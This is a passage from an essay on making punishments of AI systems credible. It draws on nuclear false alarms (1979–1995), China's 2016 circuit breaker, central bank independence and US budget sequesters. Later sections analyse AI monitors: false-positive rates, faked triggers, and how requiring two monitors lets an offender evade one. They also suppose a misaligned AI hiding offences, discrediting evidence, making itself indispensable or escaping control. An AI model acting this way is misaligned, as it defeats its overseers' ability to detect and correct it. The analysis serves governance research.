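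They discuss three other options. The United States could build forces that survive a surprise attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail, but it would have to accept being hit first. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they call antithetical to American values. Or it could station its own fast missiles near its rivals' borders, hoping that the shared danger would lead to arms control talks. Their fourth option is an AI system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack, and the AI would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces.

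Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that the system they propose would go well beyond Perimeter because it would assess the incoming threat and select the response. It would also act earlier, a difference that matters at least as much. Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. A system built to save minutes would have to act on signs of incoming missiles, when a mistake is most likely, and possibly while the president was alive and able to object. It would therefore lose the one advantage Thompson claims for Perimeter, that it allows people to wait.

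They concede that AI often fails, and that a system cannot learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, as a computer learned the board game Go. They also say that choosing this option over the others is not their main concern. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, nevertheless summarized their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. His summary fits their proposal, since the AI would direct the response.

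O'Brien (2019) replied the following month in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat was not new. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider that rides into space on a missile, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary warhead, so it gives a president more time to respond. Russia's nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, cannot reach a command base in Nebraska. Soviet submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War. Some American missile submarines are always at sea, so a strike on the capital would not destroy them.

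His second objection is that the data would be unreliable. In Go, both players can see every stone on the board. Before a war, an enemy has every reason to feed false information to the other side's sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy them. People would struggle to judge what was happening, and O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens this comparison with human judgment, but a better reasoner can still reach a false conclusion from corrupted or missing data. O'Brien would let AI help analysts sort intelligence but not decide. To protect the chain of command, he suggests mobile command posts, backup communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or simply letters of last resort.

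### Promises of human control

Official American policy is consistent with O'Brien's position. The US Department of Defense's nuclear handbook requires explicit presidential authorization for any use of nuclear weapons. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control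 of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included it. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

Neither government has backed these promises with a commitment device or named a penalty for breaking them. Checking compliance would be difficult, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can establish whether software waits for a person's approval. The wording is also loose enough that Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would comply, since officers make the final decision, even if they have trained for years to follow a checklist and have nobody left to consult. So would a system that gave a president six minutes to approve a computer's recommendation. To make human control more than a formality, the two governments would have to say how much time and information the person must have, and whether refusing is a real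 option.

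## False alarms and faked triggers, from NORAD in 1979 to China's stock market in 2016

Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia produced four well-documented false alarms of nuclear attack. Each time, people examined the evidence and decided not to launch. An automatic system would have relied on its trigger alone. Anyone building an automatic punishment for AI systems would face the same problem with false alarms, and would also have to consider who might trigger it deliberately.

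### A test attack on a live screen

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet strike, with more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon, at its backup command post in Maryland and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the matching displays made a local glitch seem unlikely.

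In a memo forwarded by Odom (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had moved onto the live display and nobody could explain why. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact fault could not be reproduced.

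Satellites that sense the heat of missile engines were working normally and had detected no launches, and radars had found no missiles in flight. Some of this data reached the other command posts without passing through NORAD's computers, so officers there noticed within a minute that it contradicted the screens. They judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. At least ten fighters took off anyway, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that the alarm had activated no nuclear-armed aircraft, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that bomber crews went to their planes.

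A similar accident had already happened in the Soviet Union. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a senior party official's visit in January 1978, without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached every higher command post. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

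### A 46-cent chip

Just before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and seconds later it showed 200. The screen then cleared, but six minutes after the first warning it showed 2,020 long-range missiles. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown's next report to Carter, adds that the Pentagon's screen showed nothing unusual until twelve minutes after the first warning. At one point a display indicated that 220 missiles had already landed.

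The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains how it could produce a false warning. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending.

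Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts disagreed. It still took 32 minutes to close the incident. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a high-level threat conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedures, such a conference triggered the launch of a command plane in the Pacific, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

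Engineers installed a program to catch the error if it came back. The error came back three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, and the program failed to stop it.

During one of the American alarms, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm came in the middle of the night, while the November one began shortly before 9 a.m., according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear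 Age*.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had no time limit for his decision, but he knew that every second he waited left the country's leaders less time. He told them the system had malfunctioned. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50 and said he was sure it was false only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded.

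Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alert. Colleagues who checked for the missiles by other means could not see any. The system was new, and he found it suspicious that the alert had passed all 28 or 29 security checks. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The alert was false. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like rocket flames.

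According to the BBC, Petrov may have saved the world by not passing on the alarm. Podvig thinks the danger has been somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain of command automatically, and higher-ranking officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they hadn't, Soviet procedure was to send a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order, and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) goes further and quotes a retired general who says the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control system. This is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which the military had formally accepted them nine months earlier.

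Forden is less reassuring and thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Podvig's account of the procedure makes this seem less likely, provided frightened leaders would have followed it. Petrov made a good decision with poor information, but the rule that leaders should wait for explosions before launching was probably the stronger protection, because it didn't depend on who was on duty.

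### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military's European command. A Russian radar detected it and raised an alarm. Forden says its path resembled that of a missile fired from an American submarine to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

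The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, but the Russians had no explanation for it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators.

The alert lasted a few minutes. The Nuclear Museum quotes President Boris Yeltsin as saying the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the missile with his commanders "from beginning to end". Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin a day after the launch. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but reports that Moscow quickly realised its mistake. The rocket was flying away from Russia, and Forden argues that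 satellites watching the American missile fields must have shown that no wider attack was under way.

### What an automatic system would have done

Whether an automatic system would have retaliated depends on what its trigger required. The table compares three possible triggers.

| Alarm | Warning computer reports an attack | Satellites and radars both detect it | Nuclear weapons explode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
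| NORAD, 1979 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| NORAD, 1980 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Fires if one missile is enough | Does not fire | Does not fire |

Requiring at least 100 missiles would have prevented retaliation in 1983 and 1995, but not in 1979 or 1980. Requiring both satellites and radars to detect an attack would have prevented it all four times. But in 1995 this would have worked partly because the Russian satellites were monitoring missile fields in the United States, so they might also have missed a real missile launched from a submarine near Norway.

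Strategic Air Command had a rule close to the one in the first column, which told its duty officer to alert the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. On 3 June 1980 the crews were starting their engines within about two minutes, and they did so again on 6 June, although the equipment was already known to be faulty. This did little harm because the crews could switch the engines off. Afterwards, the command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's warning with data direct from the sensors.

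People sometimes refuse a mistaken order that a machine would carry out. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the rest recognised the order as an error. He thinks Soviet officers were quick to suspect a malfunction because they knew how unreliable their equipment was. If so, a more reliable system would produce fewer false alarms, but officers would be more likely to believe those that occurred.

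Waiting for explosions is the safest of the three triggers, and Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect them, but the country has to be hit first. For AI systems, the risk of waiting depends on whether the aim is punishment or containment. Containment has to be quick, because the harm continues until someone stops it. A punishment can deter just as well if it comes a week after the offence, as long as the AI cannot escape it in the meantime. So there is usually no need to punish an AI on the first ambiguous signal, even when there is a good reason to disconnect it.

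### China's circuit breaker

A trigger can also go off because people know its threshold. Between June and August 2015, the CSI 300, China's main index of large company shares, fell by 45 percent. The government responded with a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too far. From 1 January 2016, a rise or fall of 5 percent in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent would close the market for the rest of the day.

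On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index was down 5 percent by 1:12 p.m. The loss reached 7 percent at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On Thursday the index fell 5 percent within twelve minutes of opening. Trading resumed at 9:57, and a minute later the market closed for the day. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, after four days of trading. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the regulator said the rule had not had the expected effect and had made prices more volatile.

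Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. Traders who fear that the market is about to close sell early, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices of futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a later date. As the index approached the threshold, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price change would be downwards stayed about the same, but sudden large jumps in price became more likely. Traders also became more eager to trade immediately, while the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow. In a comparison period without the circuit breaker, the researchers found no such link between jumps and distance from the threshold, even though the index also moved far enough to have triggered a halt.

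*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, however, found no magnet effect between the 5 percent and 7 percent thresholds. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. The case for a magnet effect is plausible, but the rule was in force for only four trading days, so unrelated bad news that week could look like an effect of the circuit breaker.

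A published threshold for shutting down an AI service could cause a rush like the one before a trading halt. Businesses that saw the service approaching the threshold might hurry to finish their work or copy their data, and monitors might mistake the surge in activity for misbehaviour. An AI system that had come close to the threshold by accident might also conclude that it had little time left to act, and take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

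### Why most punishments could hit the innocent

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real offences are rare enough. Suppose a monitor checks 10 million actions by AI systems, of which one in 100,000 is a real offence. It catches 90 percent of offences and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent actions.

| | Number of actions | Number flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real offences | 100 | 90 |
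| Innocent actions | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

If every flag led to an automatic punishment, about 99 percent of the roughly 10,090 punishments would hit the innocent. Catching every offence would barely change this, since it would add only ten correct punishments. Reducing false alarms would help far more, but their rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.0009 percent for even half of the punishments to be deserved.

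The same monitor would do much better with a common offence. If one action in 100 were an offence, only about 10 percent of punishments would hit the innocent. But the offences for which people most want an automatic response, such as an AI escaping from its developer's control, are probably among the rarest. Successful deterrence makes the problem worse. If the threat of punishment cut offences to one in a million actions, the monitor would catch 9 offences and still flag 10,000 innocent actions.

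NORAD held 3,703 routine reviews of sensor data between January 1979 and June 1980, according to Hart and Goldwater. Officers held another 147 reviews because a detection might have been a threat to North America, and called four higher-level threat conferences. Besides the two computer errors, the conferences dealt with an old rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training exercise in which one missile appeared to take an unusual path. None of these events was an attack, so a punishment triggered by any of them would have been a mistake.

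### How a small yearly risk adds up

An automatic punishment also has to avoid mistakes for as long as it is switched on. If it has a 1 percent chance of firing falsely in any year, the chance of at least one false firing in 30 years is about 26 percent (1 − 0.99^30). If ten countries or companies each had such a device, and their faults were unrelated, the chance that at least one would fire falsely within 30 years would be about 95 percent.

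A single device would need a yearly risk of false firing below about 1 in 3,000 to keep the risk over 30 years below 1 percent. Podvig reports that Soviet engineers had an even stricter standard and wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. It is hard to know whether a device meets such a standard, because even one with a yearly risk of 1 percent would probably go ten years without a false firing.

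The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each year. Engineers can lower it by repairing faults, but they tend to repair the one that caused the last alarm. After the alarm of November 1979, the US military changed its procedures for connecting test computers, and seven months later a failed chip caused another false alarm. In 1981 the GAO, which audits government spending for Congress, expected NORAD's changes to prevent both kinds of error. In 1985 it found that false events were still occurring, parts were becoming obsolete and the software was difficult to change. The risk may also rise in a crisis, when people are more inclined to believe an alarm.

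### Who would fake a trigger

All these figures are for accidents. Someone who fakes a trigger chooses when to do it and can keep trying, so a low rate of accidental false alarms is weak evidence of how well a device would resist faked triggers.

Several parties might gain from faking the trigger for a punishment against an AI system, and the more damaging the punishment, the more they could gain. If an alarm automatically suspended a company's AI service for a month, many of its customers would move to a rival, so the rival would have a motive to cause a false alarm. A hostile state could use another country's shutdown mechanism to cut off a service that the country's hospitals and banks rely on, perhaps during a military crisis. Another AI system might fake a trigger to remove a competitor for computing power or a system that monitors it.

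The AI that the device is supposed to deter could also benefit from false alarms, as long as they did not lead to a punishment it minded. After enough of them, people might ignore the alarm or switch the device off. In 1980, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that came after false data.

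They also recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is happening from those who respond to it. The same principle would help with AI. A company should not run the monitor that decides whether its rival's system is punished, and an AI system should not monitor another if it would gain from that system's removal.

The usual technical safeguard is to require several sensors to agree. In 1979 four command posts displayed the same attack, but this was no better evidence than a single display because all four showed the same computer's error. The satellites and radars were more useful because they measured different things (heat and reflected radio waves), and some of their data reached the command posts by a separate route.

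Suppose that a second monitor, as accurate as the one in the earlier example, checks the same 10 million actions, and that the system punishes only when both flag an action. If their errors are unrelated, they jointly flag 81 real offences and about 10 innocent actions, so about 11 percent of punishments hit the innocent. If one in ten of each monitor's false alarms instead comes from a fault that affects both, they jointly flag about 1,000 innocent actions, and the share rises to about 93 percent.

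A person faking an offence will look for whatever the monitors have in common. Two monitors from different companies may still rely on the same records, underlying AI model or few employees, so one piece of false evidence could fool both. Requiring both monitors to agree also makes real offences easier to hide, since an offender has to evade only one. In the example, adding the second monitor reduces offences caught from 90 to 81 even if nobody tries to evade it.

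## Central banks and the problem of keeping a promise

A government that controls the money supply faces much the same problem as the humans in the threat game. It wants people to believe it will keep inflation low, but once they believe it, it can gain by letting inflation rise. Many countries have responded by handing that control to an independent central bank. Economists have studied the problem for about half a century, so central banks offer some of the best evidence on whether an institution, rather than a machine, can make a commitment believable.

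### Inflation that gains nothing

In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. For example, if firms and workers set wages expecting stable prices, but prices then rise, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that wants more jobs therefore has a reason to create surprise inflation. But people who understand this will expect the inflation, so it will create no jobs. A government that always picks the best policy for the current situation ends up with too much inflation and unemployment at its normal rate. In the model, this can happen even if the policymaker considers the whole future.

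Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the argument a simple form. In each period the policymaker tries to minimise this loss:

L = aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much society gains from each point of surprise inflation. The gain may come from extra jobs or a fall in the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that a surprise of 1 percent would have cut the real value of American public debt in 1981 by about $10 billion.

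People have already formed their expectations when the policymaker acts, so πᵉ is fixed. Raising inflation slightly adds aπ to the loss for each extra point and takes away b. The policymaker keeps raising it until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But people can do the same calculation, so they expect b/a as well. The surprise is zero, and only the cost of inflation remains. If a = 1 and b = 4, the possible outcomes are:

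| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government binds itself to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The government is free to choose, and people know it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| People expect zero inflation, and the government breaks its promise | 0 | 4 | −8 |

A negative loss is a gain, so the government does best by breaking a promise that people believe. It cannot do this regularly, because people would stop believing its promises. A larger b makes the problem worse. If b rose to 6, perhaps because of a recession, inflation would rise to 6 percent and the loss to 18. People would still expect the inflation, so it would create no extra jobs.

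### How far reputation helps

A government that faces the same decision repeatedly has a reputation to protect. In Barro and Gordon's model, if the government breaks its promise, people expect 4 percent inflation in the next period and then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore reduces the government's loss by 8 now and increases it by 8 one period later. Because the government cares somewhat less about later losses, the gain is slightly larger than the penalty, so nobody believes the promise.

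People will believe a less ambitious promise. If the government weighs a loss in the next period at a fraction q of the same loss today, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). That is about 0.2 percent when q is 0.9 and about 1.3 percent when q is 0.5. Barro and Gordon expect q to be low in wartime, when a high b also makes inflation most tempting, so reputation restrains the government least then.

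Longer periods of distrust would enforce the promise better. In the basic model they would do no harm, because the government never breaks a promise that people believe. But Barro and Gordon point out that inflation may also rise by accident, and people may be unable to tell an accident from a broken promise. People would then sometimes punish the government for accidents, so the best length would probably be limited. Reputation also fails if everyone knows when the last period will be. The government has no future trust to lose in that period, so it will break its promise. People foresee this, so the government has no reason to keep its promise in the period before either, and so on back to the start.

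### A stricter decision-maker

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a central banker who minded inflation four times as much would choose 1 percent instead of 4, which would cut the public's loss from 8 to 0.5. In a later essay, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff explains that the legislature may sincerely complain that this banker keeps interest rates too high, because once people have formed their expectations it would prefer more inflation. It will still reappoint the banker, because people expect lower inflation while the banker is in charge.

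A banker who cared only about preventing inflation would be a poor choice, because inflation is sometimes worth having. Rogoff's example is a country that needs to reduce the real value of its debts to prepare for a war. Suppose b is 0 in half of all years and 8 in the other half, and the banker learns which only after people have formed their expectations. The public still has a = 1.

| Weight the banker puts on inflation | Inflation when b = 0 | Inflation when b = 8 | Public's average loss |
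| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, the same as the public | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| No inflation at any price | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The public does best with a banker who is twice as strict as it is. The strictest banker is no better for the public than one who shares its preferences, because the benefit of low expected inflation is offset by the losses in years when inflation would have been useful. When shocks are smaller, the best banker is stricter. If b varied only between 3 and 5, the best weight would be 17.

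*Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes an improvement that works if changes in unemployment do not persist. The central banker gives inflation the same weight as the public does but aims for a rate below the public's ideal. In the example, a banker who aimed 4 points lower would reduce the average loss to −8.

Rogoff also considers writing the policy into a constitution. He thinks that this would be too rigid, because nobody can foresee every shock, and that a vague exception for emergencies would invite abuse. A more detailed rule would be harder for the public to monitor.

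He takes seriously the objection that a central bank's independence is only nominal, because the government that created the bank can overrule it whenever they really disagree. He replies that overruling it takes time, since legislatures hold hearings and debates, and people who benefit from the bank's policy can stall. If surprise inflation has only short-lived benefits, a short delay may remove the temptation. But he also finds it plausible that reputation ultimately sustains every rule. On this view, even a constitution survives because people expect that revoking it would lead to something worse.

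### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen developed countries and found that inflation was more likely to be high and variable where politicians controlled the central bank. It found little evidence that political control affected growth or unemployment. This roughly fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which governments that are free to inflate get more inflation but no more jobs. The results give less support to Rogoff's warning, because unemployment and growth were not noticeably more variable where central banks were independent. Perhaps none of those banks was strict enough for the added variability to show.

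The link between independence and low inflation does not prove that independence causes low inflation. The Congressional Research Service, in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, notes that independence may be only the immediate reason for it. For instance, voters who hate inflation might both demand an independent bank and punish any government that let prices rise. The Service also questions how researchers turn legal arrangements into numerical scores, and objects that some samples mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks behave very differently under the two systems.

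The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no strongly independent central banks in the 1980s and 28 in 2003. It finds that independence explains much more of the fall in inflation in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. Independence probably helps lower inflation, but how much seems to depend on the country.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

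Recent disputes over the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, have tested how long a legal commitment lasts when a president opposes it. By law, a president can dismiss a Federal Reserve governor only for cause. President Trump spent months demanding lower interest rates. He also tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases about such protections. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it ruled that presidents can fire the heads of other independent agencies at will, overturning a unanimous decision that had stood for 91 years (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). In *Trump v. Cook* it kept the protection for Fed governors. The votes were 6–3 and 5–4 respectively (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). The Cook ruling was narrow, as the administration lost because it had not let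 Cook argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The court left open how much independence the Fed has (Rugaber, 2026, *What the Supreme Court’s ruling in the Cook case means*).

The Fed has kept making its own decisions. In June it voted 12–0 against the rate cut Trump wanted (Kuttner, 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady*). In September it raised rates, and Trump said he stood by Kevin Warsh, the chairman he had picked. *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump's Ire* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that Warsh had reset the relationship "for now". Trump is still trying to remove Cook, and in October he set up a committee to investigate her (PBS News, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). Cook has refused to appear before it and called the process unfair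 (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*).

The Fed's independence has held, but by only one vote on the legal question. The other agencies lost a similar protection without any vote in Congress, because a new majority of judges read the Constitution differently. A legal commitment like this lasts only while enough of the people who could end it prefer to keep it. It may also weaken before anyone ends it, since businesses setting next year's prices have to guess whether the central bank will still be independent by then.

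### Binding other people

Trump was resisting a restriction that earlier politicians had placed on presidents. This fits the political theorist Jon Elster's objection, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), to treating constitutions as commitment devices. Elster changed his mind about constitutions partly because his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, told him that politicians never want to tie their own hands, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. The book's title refers to the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. Elster points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

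*Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza on the Persians, whose kings could not repeal a law once it was in force. Spinoza took this example from the Book of Daniel, but the story there supports Seip's view better than Spinoza's. Officials persuade the king to sign an irrevocable law to trap Daniel, and the king has to throw him to the lions even though he wants to save him.

Binding someone else can still make a threat credible, because credibility depends only on whether the person who decides later can back down. But people who never agreed to a commitment have more reason to look for a way out of it, and the people who impose it may want something besides credibility. An AI company might support a strict shutdown law because its rivals' systems are more likely to violate it, and a government might exempt its own military's AI.

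### An agency with no stake in the AI

The theory of central banking carries over to AI fairly directly.

| Monetary policy | Punishing an AI system |
| --- | --- |
| The temptation to create surprise inflation | The temptation to keep a valuable system running after an offence |
| The inflation people expect | The punishment the AI expects |
| A central banker who is stricter than the public | An agency that gains nothing from the system's use |
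| A war or other shock | An emergency in which people badly need the system |

In the threat game, the humans got 6 by letting the offence pass and 3 by punishing it. If 4 of those 6 points came from continuing to use the AI, an agency that ignored this benefit would value letting the offence pass at 2 and punishing it at 3, so it would punish. To be indifferent to the benefit, the agency would need a budget that did not depend on AI companies, staff who owned no shares in them, and no need for the system in its own work.

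Indifference may not be enough, though. Rogoff's central banker actively dislikes inflation, whereas an official who simply has nothing to gain from an AI service might give in to the first complaint from a hospital. The agency would need its own reason to punish, such as a reputation for enforcing its rules that it wants to protect. But if it cared only about punishing offences, it might shut down a system over a minor violation while doctors were using it to manage an epidemic.

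In the United States, *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it harder to create an independent agency that can order AI shutdowns. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reasoning that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power and the president must therefore control it. The same rule would probably apply to a shutdown agency. Jones Day (2026) attributes the Fed's exception to a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. AI regulation has no such tradition. A president who wanted to keep a popular AI service running could then fire the officials who were about to shut it down.

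The parallel with central banks also has limits. A central bank can build a record by keeping inflation low month after month, but an AI agency could show its resolve only when a system misbehaved. If its threats worked, it might go years without punishing anything, and nobody would know whether it was strict or had never faced a hard case.

Businesses and workers try to predict what a central bank will do, but they seldom try to disable it. A misaligned AI might hide its offences, persuade officials that the evidence against it was faulty, or make itself so useful that politicians abolished the agency responsible for punishing it.

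A central bank that loses the public's trust can earn it back, which takes one period in Barro and Gordon's model. Serious defiance by an AI might instead lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. An AI that expected this would have no later punishment to fear, like a government in its last period.

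## The US budget sequester and the return of UN sanctions on Iran

Even a strict and independent agency can decide not to punish when the time comes. A law can make this less likely by reversing the default, so that the penalty takes effect on a set date unless somebody gathers enough votes to stop it. The US Congress has twice used this design to force itself to agree on the budget. The UN Security Council used it in 2015 to hold Iran to a nuclear agreement. All three penalties eventually took effect.

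### Gramm–Rudman–Hollings

In 1985 the US federal deficit was $212 billion, then a record in dollar terms. Members of Congress may want a smaller deficit in future and still vote for more spending each year, a problem known as time inconsistency. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, signed in December 1985, set a deficit limit that would fall each year and reach zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too far above the limit, the president had to order a sequester, meaning automatic spending cuts large enough to close the gap. Half of the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security pensions, interest on the debt and some programmes for the poor were exempt.

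Under the law, the budget offices of Congress and the White House sent their estimates to the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO. He made the final calculation of how much to cut, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down this step by seven votes to two. The court held that deciding the cuts was part of carrying out the law, and that Congress could not give that work to an official it could remove. Congress could remove the Comptroller General for causes such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought this removal power posed little danger, partly because the president could veto a resolution to remove the Comptroller General.

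Congress had prepared for this ruling with a fallback, under which the cuts would take effect only if both houses voted for them and the president signed. Inaction therefore favoured more spending again. Congress did vote to confirm $11.7 billion of cuts that had begun that spring. In 1987 it restored the automatic trigger by giving the final calculation to the president's budget office. This met the court's objection, but the office measuring the deficit now worked for the president, who was partly responsible for that deficit.

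The same 1987 law raised the limits and moved the target date for a balanced budget to 1993. The table gives the original and revised limits in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Limit in 1985 law | Limit in 1987 law | Actual deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

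The deficit exceeded the limit in force every year, usually without a large penalty, because the penalty depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year rather than on the actual deficit. An optimistic forecast of economic growth was enough to avoid it. Congress also moved a military payday from October 1989 to late September, which shifted about $3 billion of spending into a fiscal year that had already been assessed. When automatic cuts were triggered, Congress usually softened them. It replaced a $23 billion sequester in 1987 with a negotiated deal, and cancelled most of a $16 billion one two years later.

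The threat probably did most to change behaviour in 1990. A weakening economy and the cost of rescuing failed savings banks had pushed up the deficit forecast, and the law now called for cuts of more than $80 billion, roughly a third of the spending it could cut. President George H. W. Bush had promised not to raise taxes, but he agreed with Congress on a package of tax rises and spending cuts worth about $500 billion over five years. The package also replaced the fixed deficit limits with annual spending caps and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts or benefits. These rules had a better trigger because they responded to decisions Congress controlled, whereas a recession can raise the deficit even when nobody has broken a promise.

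### The sequester of 2013

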